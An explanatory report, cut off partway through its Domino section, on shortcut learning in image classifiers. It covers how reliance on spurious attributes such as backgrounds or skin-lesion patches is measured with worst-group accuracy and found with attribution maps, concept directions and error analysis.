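# Detecting and Unlearning Shortcuts in Neural Networks

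## What a shortcut is and how reliance on it is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as the kind of animal shown. Engineers train the network by running it on thousands of examples with known answers, called labels, and adjusting the weights a little at a time to bring its predictions closer to the labels. This process favors correct predictions regardless of which part of the image they are based on. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, and it may then miss a cow on a beach.

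*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) grouped failures of this kind under the name shortcut learning. Researchers had previously used many names for them, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioner's face. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Identifying what the rule relies on helps in removing it, so this report defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data but relies on a feature irrelevant to the intended task. That feature, such as the grass in a photo of a cow, is called the spurious attribute, and a feature relevant to the task, such as the cow's shape, is called a core feature. A spurious attribute left over from data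 collection, such as a ruler or a date stamp in a medical image, is usually called an artefact.

Much of the research uses a few image datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built one of them, Waterbirds, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that in the training set 95% of the waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The paper also uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, for the task of predicting whether a person's hair is blond or dark. Gender is the spurious attribute because the collection has very few blond men.

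The archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) holds close-up photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Some of the photographs show a coloured calibration patch beside the lesion, and nobody planned for these patches to correlate with benign lesions. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

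| Dataset | Label | Core feature | Spurious attribute | Images | Rarest combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | the bird | water or land background | 4,795 (training) | waterbird on land: 56 |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | the hair | gender | 162,770 (training) | blond man: 1,387 |
| ISIC | benign or malignant | the lesion | coloured patch | 21,804 (all) | malignant with patch: 0 |

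### Correlated, encoded, used

Three claims about a spurious attribute are easily confused but need separate evidence: that it correlates with the label in the data, that the network encodes it, and that the network uses it to predict.

Correlation is a property of the dataset, so it can be established by counting, without training a network. The patch counts establish it for ISIC. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) use "spurious correlation" only for this property of the data, and "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on the correlation.

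In a network that classifies images, all the layers before the last turn the image into a long list of numbers, called the representation. The last layer, the classifier head, turns the representation into a prediction, usually by computing a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. The network encodes the background if one can work out from the representation alone whether the bird was over water or land. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) looked for this in a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and in a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of small tiles. It projected the representations of training images onto a flat map that places similar ones close together. In the ResNet-18, the classes were separate, but within each class the images clustered by background or by patch. In the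 vision transformer, images with the same spurious attribute blended together across the classes.

Such a map is good evidence that the representation encodes the background but little evidence that the model uses it, because use depends on the head. Suppose the representation is a vector z, and water and land backgrounds differ along one direction v in it. A linear head computes a score w · z + b, where w holds the head's weights and b is a constant. If w · v is zero, moving z along v does not change the score, so the background has no influence on the prediction even though it can still be recovered from z.

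To show that a model uses an attribute, one has to change the attribute, keep everything else fixed and check whether the prediction changes. Nauta and colleagues trained a VGG16, an older standard image network, on ISIC, then pasted coloured patches into malignant test images. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it flags as malignant, fell from 0.886 to 0.191.

The shortcut does not account for all of that drop. When Nauta and colleagues trained a second classifier on images from which they had erased the patches, inserting patches also lowered its sensitivity, from 0.839 to 0.512. That classifier had little opportunity to associate patches with benign lesions, so an unfamiliar object in the image probably lowers sensitivity by itself. Subtracting the second classifier's drop from the original one gives a rough estimate of the learned association's effect, a little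 over half of the original drop. Removing patches had a milder effect than inserting them. When skin was painted over the patches in benign images, the original classifier's specificity (the share of benign lesions that it correctly clears) fell from 0.999 to 0.788. It still classified most of these images correctly, so it was relying on other features as well as the patches.

### Why standard training rewards the shortcut

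Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation in the technical literature, looks for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss is a number for how wrong one prediction is, and the quantity to minimise over n training examples is

(1/n) × [loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n].

This sum weights every example equally and does not depend on which feature led to a right answer. On Waterbirds, the rule "water means waterbird, land means landbird" is right on 95% of the training images without using any information about the birds. The 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the terms.

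Steinmann and colleagues collect several reasons why networks often rely on an available shortcut instead of learning to recognise the birds. Training tends to find the simpler of two rules that fit the data, and a background is often simpler to recognise than a bird. The core feature can also be noisier than the spurious attribute, which makes the spurious attribute the better predictor on the data at hand. Finally, large networks can memorise the few exceptions one by one, so they can fit the training data without learning what a waterbird looks like.

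Sagawa and colleagues' results fit the account of memorised exceptions. With standard training, a ResNet-50 (a deeper relative of the ResNet-18) classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including the waterbirds on land. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% for the worst combination of bird and background. The training figures did not reveal this gap or the one for CelebA, where the two accuracies were 94.8% and 41.1%.

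An ordinary test set does not reveal whether a network relies on a shortcut, because the data are usually split at random into training and test parts, and a correlation that holds in one also holds in the other. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three do equally well on a random test split. When the experimenters moved the objects, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on position. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because its design makes it treat an object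 the same way wherever it appears. The rule a network learns therefore depends partly on its architecture, and not only on the training data and the loss.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

The standard remedy for an uninformative test set is to break the results down by group. A group is all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four. The shortcut gives the right answer on aligned examples, which are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and the wrong answer on conflicting examples, which are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Average accuracy is the share of all test images that the network gets right. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where it is lowest.

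Le and colleagues, whose main subject is what single neurons respond to, report the four figures for a ResNet-18 after standard training on Waterbirds, with conflicting examples making up 5% of each class. Accuracy was 0.99 for landbirds on land, 0.78 for landbirds on water, 0.46 for waterbirds on land and 0.91 for waterbirds on water. The test set holds 2,255, 2,255, 642 and 642 images in these groups, 5,794 in all, so the average is

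(2,255 × 0.99 + 2,255 × 0.78 + 642 × 0.46 + 642 × 0.91) / 5,794 = 0.84.

The worst group is waterbirds on land, at 0.46. On a task with two possible answers, that is slightly worse than tossing a coin.

Le and colleagues then repeated the training with other shares of conflicting examples, including 0% and 50%, while keeping the total number of images the same. At 50%, the background has no correlation with the label.

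| Conflicting share in training | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.22 |

(The averages here all weight the groups by their size in the test set. Le and colleagues print 0.91 in the 50% row, which is the plain mean of the four groups.)

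As the share of conflicting examples in training falls, accuracy on the aligned groups holds steady or rises, while accuracy on the conflicting groups collapses. Reducing their share from 50% to 25% lowers average accuracy by one point and worst-group accuracy by nine. Even at 0%, the network learns something about birds, since it correctly classifies 34% of landbirds on water. If it used only the background, it would get these images right only when it mistook water for land, which would happen in about 6% of cases, judging by its errors on waterbirds on water.

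The 50% row also shows that worst-group accuracy depends on more than reliance on the shortcut. There is no shortcut to learn in that row, yet accuracy is 0.83 for the worst group and 0.98 for landbirds. Waterbirds are harder for this network on any background, probably because the training set has more than three landbirds for every waterbird. A cleaner measure is the difference in accuracy between the same birds on two backgrounds, which is available here because the test set uses the same cut-out birds in both groups of a class. At a conflicting share of 5%, accuracy for waterbirds is 0.91 on water and 0.46 on land, a difference of 0.45. At 50%, the difference is close to zero.

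The same caution applies to skin lesions. The ISIC archive has no malignant lesion with a patch, so Le and colleagues inserted patches into 821 malignant test images. Their ResNet-18 scored 0.37 on these images and 0.57 on malignant images without a patch. The patch accounts for 20 points, so the 0.37 alone would make the shortcut look more severe than it is. Most of the remaining errors are failures to recognise melanoma at all.

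Average accuracy depends on how common each group is in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in their Waterbirds test set, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. They then computed the average by weighting the groups by their share of the training data, while Le and colleagues weighted them by their share of the test set. Both teams trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way and found similar worst-group accuracies (60.0% and 63%), but Sagawa and colleagues reported an average of 97.3% and Le and colleagues reported 88%. The weighting Sagawa and colleagues used would raise the average for the ResNet-18 in the worked example from 0.84 to 0.96. Averages from different papers are therefore comparable only when the weighting is the same.

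Worst-group accuracy avoids this dependence, but it requires someone to have already identified the spurious attribute and labelled it in every test image. It also measures only the network's outputs, so checking whether the representation still encodes the attribute requires different tests.

### Hard cases for the definition

The definition depends on the word "irrelevant", which can be hard to apply, particularly in medical images. Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin near a lesion with a violet surgical pen. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand et al., 2025) cites skin markers as an artefact that can have a medical meaning without any causal effect on the outcome. The ink does not make a mole malignant, but doctors presumably mark suspicious moles more often, so it carries information about the diagnosis. Whether the ink counts as spurious depends on what the network is for.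 If a clinic wants a second opinion on the lesion itself, the ink is spurious however well it predicts the diagnosis, because a prediction based on it only repeats the doctor's own suspicion.

Relying on a shortcut can also do harm. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a network approved as a medical device in the European market. Researchers photographed 130 lesions with and without pen marks and ran both sets through the network. With the marks, specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, and false alarms among the 107 benign moles rose from 17 to 58. The researchers suggest that marks may have been more common among the melanomas in the training data.

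A patch is irrelevant to the diagnosis whether it lies on a mole or beside it, but reliance on it is harder to measure when it covers the mole, because accuracy may drop only because the patch hides the evidence. Pahde and colleagues note that masking out such an artefact can also remove important information. To avoid this problem in their insertion test, Nauta and colleagues discarded every image in which the pasted patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of 492. They then ran a control in which they filled the area under each patch with artificial skin. The malignancy scores barely changed in the control, so the patches themselves had caused the drop in the insertion test.

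Skin tone is a harder case because the network receives both skin tone and lesion colour as colour, but only lesion colour is a core feature for melanoma. Pahde and colleagues warn that a network's internal features for suspicious colour patterns may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone. The definition of a shortcut still applies, since one can say which of the two is irrelevant. But the network may not represent them separately, and suppressing its response to skin tone could weaken its response to the lesion. Dividing patients into groups is also difficult, because skin tone varies continuously and someone has to choose the boundary between "light" and "dark".

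Texture is also hard to classify as either a shortcut or a core feature. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, and they treat this as shortcut learning. But texture is relevant to what an animal is, so under the definition by relevance it is a core feature that these networks weight far too heavily, and removing it altogether would be a mistake.

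Finally, the correlation may hold wherever the model is used. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, and Steinmann and colleagues call such a correlation world-induced, as opposed to one that arises only from how people sampled the data. Someone who sorts photographs from the same habitats as the training set might see no reason to object to a model that uses the background. Le and colleagues' results give this view some support. With the groups weighted as in the original training data, the ResNet-18 that learned the shortcut scores 0.96 and the one from the 50% row scores 0.95. The difference is too small to show that the shortcut helps, but the shortcut does not lower the average score.

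The two definitions differ when a rule is never tested under the conditions where it fails. By the behavioural definition of Geirhos and colleagues, such a rule is hard to tell from a good one. Steinmann and colleagues hold that the task, not the strength of a correlation, determines which features are relevant, so even a perfect correlation can be spurious. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the plumage the spurious attribute. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

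There are still two reasons to judge by relevance. First, an average that looks harmless can hide a small group with a very high error rate. The network with the 0.96 average misclassifies more than half of the waterbirds on land. Second, it is hard to know in advance whether a correlation will hold. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, a correlation that held as long as the scans came from the original hospitals.

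## Finding shortcuts in a model's explanations and internal features

Researchers must choose an attribute to group by before they can compute worst-group accuracy. To find candidate attributes, they examine which parts of an image contributed to a trained network's prediction, or what the separate parts of its representation respond to.

### Attribution maps and SpRAy

An attribution map is a picture of how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. Many of the maps discussed here come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the network's score for a class. LRP divides the score among the units of the layer below (a unit is one of the network's internal feature detectors), giving more to units that contributed more. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The total stays the same throughout, so the relevances R of the d pixel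 values add up to the score f(x):

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x).

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied LRP to an older, non-neural image classifier trained on the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. For some horse pictures, most of the relevance fell on the lower left corner, where the photograph carried a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures have one. The researchers then edited images to confirm that the classifier used the tag. Removing the tag significantly weakened its "horse" decision, and pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. A neural network trained on the same data relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its decision.

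Reading maps one at a time is slow, and a person can easily miss an artefact that appears in few images. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, sorts the maps first:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of a class.
2. Group similar maps by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a table of pairwise similarities. Large gaps between eigenvalues indicate that the maps fall into distinct groups.
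3. Plot the maps so that similar ones lie close together, and have a person inspect the clusters, especially the outlying ones, to work out what their images share.

For the horse pictures, this gave four clusters: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. SpRAy also led the researchers to a shortcut they had missed when they checked the network's maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square inputs, so the software padded the edges of each photograph. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

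A cluster shows that the model treats some images differently, but a person still has to decide whether the difference is a fault. The hurdles, for example, are not part of a horse, so relying on them to recognize one is a fault. In medicine, a specialist has to decide, because an unusual cluster may reflect a valid but rare diagnostic sign.

Clustering the maps pixel by pixel also works only if the artefact appears in roughly the same place each time. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images of skin lesions, some with rulers and some with an artificial black circle like the edge of a microscope's view. The circle always surrounds the lesion, and the images containing it formed a cluster, while the ruler images were scattered across the plot. When the researchers stopped LRP at an intermediate layer and clustered the relevances of the internal units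 instead, the ruler images grouped together, because a unit that detects rulers can be relevant wherever the ruler lies.

### Concept Relevance Propagation and the "L" marker

These internal relevances can form a table with a row for each image and a column for each unit. SpRAy compares the rows to find images that the model handles unusually. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) examines the columns to find what a unit contributes.

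*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) introduced CRP as an extension of LRP. The backward pass runs as usual down to a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one or a few units there, sets the rest to zero, and continues to the pixels. The resulting map shows which pixels contributed to the prediction through those units. To see what a unit stands for, one collects the images in which the unit's relevance is highest and crops each to the region that the map highlights. The images are chosen by relevance rather than activation because a unit can respond strongly to something that has no effect on the predicted class.

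In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) used both methods before correcting several models. One task was to estimate a child's age from a hand X-ray. Radiographers put a lead letter "L" beside the hand to mark the side of the body, and the images in the dataset are scaled so that all hands are a similar size. A young child's hand is enlarged more, along with the "L", so a network can estimate age from the letter's relative size. Using CRP, the researchers found units that responded to the "L", but they found no SpRAy cluster for it.

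They do not explain the difference. The letter's position is probably not the reason, because they ran SpRAy on internal relevances. A more likely explanation is that the letter appears in so many of the X-rays that using it is the model's normal behaviour, and SpRAy looks for unusual behaviour. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* reports a similar problem with a timestamp that its authors had added to images of the gut. They note that a dominant artefact may not stand out as an outlier, and suggest examining the large clusters as well as the outlying ones.

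SpRAy sometimes works better than CRP. When the same researchers brightened some chest X-rays to create a shortcut, CRP's plot of the units did not show it clearly, while SpRAy detected it easily. CRP also leaves more of the interpretation to people, who have to look through the units, guess what the cropped images have in common, and decide whether it is relevant to the task. Some units respond to several unrelated things, and several units may respond to the same thing.

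### Scoring and locating an artefact with a concept direction

Once a cluster or unit has turned up a few images with a suspected artefact, the next task is to find the others. Searching with a single unit is unreliable if the network spreads the artefact over many units. A concept direction avoids this by combining units. It is a vector h in the representation that points from images without the artefact towards images with it. To obtain h, researchers usually label some images by whether they contain the artefact, train a linear classifier to separate their representations, and use its weights as h.

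For a new image x with representation a(x), the bias score is the product h · a(x). Annotators review the unlabelled images from the highest score down, correct the labels, refit h and repeat.

The representation in the following invented example has two units. A band-aid raises unit 1 by one, and a brighter photograph raises both units equally. A support vector machine, which is a standard linear classifier, finds the direction h = (1, −1) from the first four images. The last column shows scores for an alternative direction, (1, 0).

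| Image | Band-aid | a(x) | Score with (1, −1) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, dark | no | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B, bright | no | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| C, dark | yes | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| D, bright | yes | (3, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| E, medium | unlabelled | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| F, medium | unlabelled | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Image E scores 1 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 1 and image F scores 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, so an annotator would check E first.

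In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, directions generally ranked skin, gut and chest images better than the best single unit did. Directions from late layers picked out chest X-rays with pacemakers, but those from early layers failed to. Of the images already labeled as free of rulers or pacemakers, the top-scoring 1% turned out to contain them.

The same direction can locate the artefact in the image. To do this, LRP explains the bias score instead of the network's class score. It starts at the chosen layer with the relevances a(x) ∘ h, where ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. For image E, these are (2 × 1, 1 × −1) = (2, −1), which sum to the bias score of 1. LRP then propagates these relevances back to the pixels, and a threshold turns the resulting map into a mask. Some removal methods need such masks, which take a lot of work to draw by hand.

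The mask covers what the network responds to, which may differ from what a person would outline. For the microscope circle, the networks responded mainly to its edge, so the masks overlapped poorly with the full dark area. The best layer for locating an artefact can also differ from the best one for ranking images. People therefore still have to supply the first labels, check the high-scoring images, and judge whether the masks are usable.

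### Distractors and pattern-based directions

The direction (1, −1) separates the labelled images in the example perfectly, but a band-aid moves the representation in the direction (1, 0), as comparing A with C or B with D shows. The classifier gives unit 2 a negative weight because subtracting it cancels the effect of brightness. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call everything in the data unrelated to the concept, such as brightness here, a distractor. A linear classifier must account for distractors to separate the two sets well, so they influence its weights.

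The remedy they propose is to reverse the regression. A linear classifier predicts the label t (artefact or no artefact) from the activations. A pattern-based direction comes from predicting each activation from the label:

h = cov(a, t) / var(t).

When the label has only two values, this points in the same direction as the average representation of images with the artefact minus the average of those without. In the example, the averages are (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the difference is (1, 0).

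The table also shows a drawback of (1, 0), which gives the bright image B, with no band-aid, a higher score than the dark image C, which has one. The classifier's direction is better for ranking images, while the pattern-based direction is better for describing what the artefact does to the representation. That description matters for editing the artefact out. Moving image D back along (1, 0) by one step gives (2, 2), which is image B. Moving it back along (1, −1) until the score is zero gives (2.5, 2.5), which removes the band-aid but also makes the photograph brighter.

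Pahde and colleagues found the same trade-off in real networks. To obtain the true direction, they used pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as an added timestamp or increased brightness. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 and on all three datasets, the pattern-based direction was closer to the true one, while the classifier's direction separated the images better. Rescaling the activations before fitting improved the classifier's direction, but it was still further from the true direction than the pattern-based one.

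A difference of averages can include features other than the artefact. Brightness cancels out in the example only because it varies equally in both sets. If every photograph with a band-aid were bright, the difference would include brightness too. Shortcuts make this problem likely because the artefact is by definition correlated with a label, so the two sets may also differ in the disease. Comparing images within one class reduces the problem.

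### BEE: naming shortcuts from the weights

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) describes BEE, a method for finding concept directions that removes the need for example images and for someone to recognise what they share. It builds on models such as CLIP, which turn both pictures and phrases into vectors in one space, so that the vector for a photograph of a lake lies near the vector for the phrase "lake". BEE uses the vector for a phrase as a concept direction.

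BEE trains a linear classifier head on the image vectors, with one weight vector for each class. The weights for a class start at the vector for its name, for example "fire truck". During training they move towards whatever helps to predict the label, including spurious attributes. Meanwhile, a captioning model describes the training images, and a keyword extractor picks phrases from the captions. A language model and a dictionary of word relations then remove every phrase that names or describes one of the classes. For each remaining phrase c and class k, the score is

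s(k, c) = w_k · M(c) − (the lowest value of w_j · M(c) over all classes j),

where w_k holds the trained weights for class k and M(c) is the vector for the phrase. A phrase scores high if it lies much closer to the weights of one class than to those of some other class. BEE sorts the phrases and keeps those before the point where the curve of scores levels off.

This calculation does not use the model's errors, so it does not need examples where the shortcut conflicts with the label. It would work on a validation set with no waterbirds on land. On the Waterbirds dataset, the phrases for landbirds included "forest", "bamboo" and "grass", and those for waterbirds included "lake", "boat" and "lifeguard".

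On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, BEE linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". To test such links, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of an animal for each prompt, with and without the suspect concept, and checked by hand that the pictures matched the prompts. They then classified the pictures with a CLIP model trained on ImageNet.

| Animal | Added concept | Animal recognised, before → after | Class linked to the concept, before → after |
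|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | firemen | 100% → 5.3% | fire truck: 0% → 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | man reading a newspaper | 47.5% → 0.9% | crossword: 0% → 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | shrimp and pasta | 99.8% → 10.6% | American lobster: 0% → 37.2% |

The last column is better evidence than the drop in recognition of the animal, which could happen simply because something else now takes up much of the picture. That would not explain why the model labels 93.4% of the peafowl pictures as a fire truck when they contain none. The evidence for the Bernese mountain dog is weaker, because the model assigned about half of the pictures with shrimp to classes other than the dog or the lobster. Three examples are also not enough to establish an error rate for the full lists of phrases.

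Other networks trained on ImageNet also did worse on the same pictures. A ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer both recognised the peafowl in 100% of the pictures without firemen, but with firemen the ResNet-50's rate fell to 30.1% and the Swin transformer's to 81.5%. Păduraru and colleagues conclude that the link comes from ImageNet rather than from CLIP, although the drop alone cannot rule out that the networks did worse because the pictures were more crowded.

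They also tested BEE on training data with all conflicting examples removed. They added a penalty that pushed the weights of all classes to be equally similar to each phrase on BEE's list. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% for a penalty on randomly chosen irrelevant phrases. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as offensive or not, it rose from 18.6% to 31.3%, compared with 19.1% for random phrases. These differences suggest that the lists contain information about the shortcuts. But on CelebA, accuracy rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

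BEE automates the naming, but it relies on a filter to pick out the phrases that are irrelevant to the task, and a person should check the result. The list for waterbirds also contains "swimming" and "flying", and it is debatable whether behaviour is irrelevant to identifying a bird. BEE can also list only what the captions mention, and a caption is unlikely to mention a faint scanner pattern in an X-ray or the padding at the edge of an aeroplane image.

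### Testing detectors with planted shortcuts

The methods found the horse tags, the padding and the "L" marker, but these successes do not show how many shortcuts the methods miss. Measuring that requires models whose shortcuts are known in advance. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) created such models by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds.

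To check that a model used the planted artefact, they added it to images that lacked it and that the model did not assign to the chosen class. If the model then assigned more than 85% of these images to that class, they counted it as relying on the shortcut. If the figure was below 10% for every artefact and every class, they counted the model as normal.

They then compared attribution maps from the two kinds of model, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 moderate. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, four attribution methods gave these results:

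| Comparison | Three methods | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, both on tagged images | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag on tagged images. The last row shows that they also tend to highlight the tag when the model does not use it, which is a false alarm. For the blur, no attribution method worked reliably on any of the comparisons.

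The middle row simulates an engineer who does not know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. This is plausible because she has no normal model to compare hers with. The maps did differ from a normal model's, however, since the similarity is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb for every method except Guided Backprop. Two normal models trained from different starting weights would also give somewhat different maps, so a similarity of 0.35 is hard to interpret without that baseline.

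They also tested TCAV, which measures how often a small step along a concept's direction raises the score for a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, but it did not detect the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the maps. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, the results for shortcut models and normal models were statistically indistinguishable, so a person has to suspect an artefact before TCAV can test for it.

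Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. Some were told about possible spurious signals and others were not. They saw attribution maps from the method SmoothGrad, TCAV results, the most influential training images, or only the predictions. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, told |
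|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had a warning and saw TCAV results rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, maps and TCAV made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject it, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale.

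### Replies to the objection

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. In a simple test with artificial maps, a perfect map scored 1.000 on the first of the three comparisons, and pure noise scored 0.965. They proposed replacing the human with a second classifier, which receives an explanation and predicts whether the model behind it relies on a shortcut. The score is the second classifier's accuracy on models it has not seen, and 0.5 means guessing.

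For each planted artefact, the researchers trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without, on simple pictures of shapes. They trained the second classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30. On the 3dshapes dataset, it identified the shortcut models from their attribution maps with at least 98.7% accuracy for each artefact. It did almost as well on images that lacked the artefact and belonged to unrelated classes, although the researchers saw nothing in those maps that a person could use. On the other dataset, dSprites, its accuracy with attribution maps was between 72% and 83%.

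So explanations can contain information about a shortcut even when people don't notice it. But engineers can't yet use this to find a shortcut they don't suspect, because the second classifier learned from 70 models with that exact shortcut, and supplying those models requires already knowing what to look for.

The discoveries made with SpRAy and CRP offer a different response to Adebayo and colleagues, who did not test the clustering of maps over a whole dataset and whose most pessimistic comparison uses only images without the artefact. A network can learn a shortcut only if the artefact is in its training data, so a search through the training images will come across it. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the aeroplane padding this way, though nobody had suspected it. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues report that they detected every artefact they considered, though no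 single method detected them all. But they had planted some of these artefacts and knew the others from earlier work, so they knew what to look for in the clusters, unlike the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study who had no warning.

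## Finding shortcuts from errors and from changes to the input

Researchers can also find a shortcut from a model's predictions, without looking inside the network. One approach is to study the images that the model gets wrong. Another is to change the image or the training and observe the effect on the predictions.

### Errors as a sign of conflicting examples

A shortcut gives the wrong answer on conflicting examples, so a model that relies on one should make many of its errors there. A list of those errors could then replace labels of the spurious attribute, which may be unavailable. A fully trained network's errors are less useful for this because it can memorise the conflicting examples, as Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 did on Waterbirds. Researchers therefore often use a model that they stopped training early or made deliberately weak, assuming that a network learns a simple shortcut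 before it memorises the conflicting examples. Just Train Twice, a method for removing shortcuts, retrains with extra weight on the examples that such a model got wrong.

The assumption is that errors and conflicting examples largely coincide. Le and colleagues' accuracies for a ResNet-18 allow a rough check. Suppose the network classifies 4,795 new images with the same mix of groups as the Waterbirds training set:

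| Group | Images | Accuracy | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (aligned) | 3,498 | 0.99 | 35 |
| Landbirds on water (conflicting) | 184 | 0.78 | 40 |
| Waterbirds on land (conflicting) | 56 | 0.46 | 30 |
| Waterbirds on water (aligned) | 1,057 | 0.91 | 95 |

Conflicting examples make up 5% of the images and 35% of the errors, so a misclassified image is more likely than average to be conflicting. But nearly two thirds of the misclassified images are aligned, and most of these show waterbirds on water that are hard for this network to classify. The list of errors also misses 170 of the 240 conflicting images. A weaker model would give different numbers, but it would also misclassify more images that are merely hard.

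Wrong labels also break the assumption. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) found ImageNet pictures of bees labeled "fly" and pictures of boars labeled "pig". The classifier's answers, "bee" and "wild boar", counted as errors although they were correct. Other pictures contained several objects, such as a computer mouse and a desktop computer, but were labeled with only one. Giving such images extra weight as conflicting examples would train the network more heavily on bad labels.

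The approach also needs some examples that conflict with the shortcut. The ISIC archive has no malignant lesion with a coloured patch, so a classifier's errors on it cannot include melanomas mistaken for benign lesions because of a patch.

### Grouping errors and putting them into words

A list of errors does not say what the images have in common. Domino, a method that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced, looks for subsets of the data that share a recognisable feature and on which the model does badly. It has three steps:

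1. Turn each image into a vector with CLIP or a similar model.
2. Fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping clusters. Each cluster has its own typical vectors, labels and predictions, so a cluster tends to contain similar images with the same kind of error.
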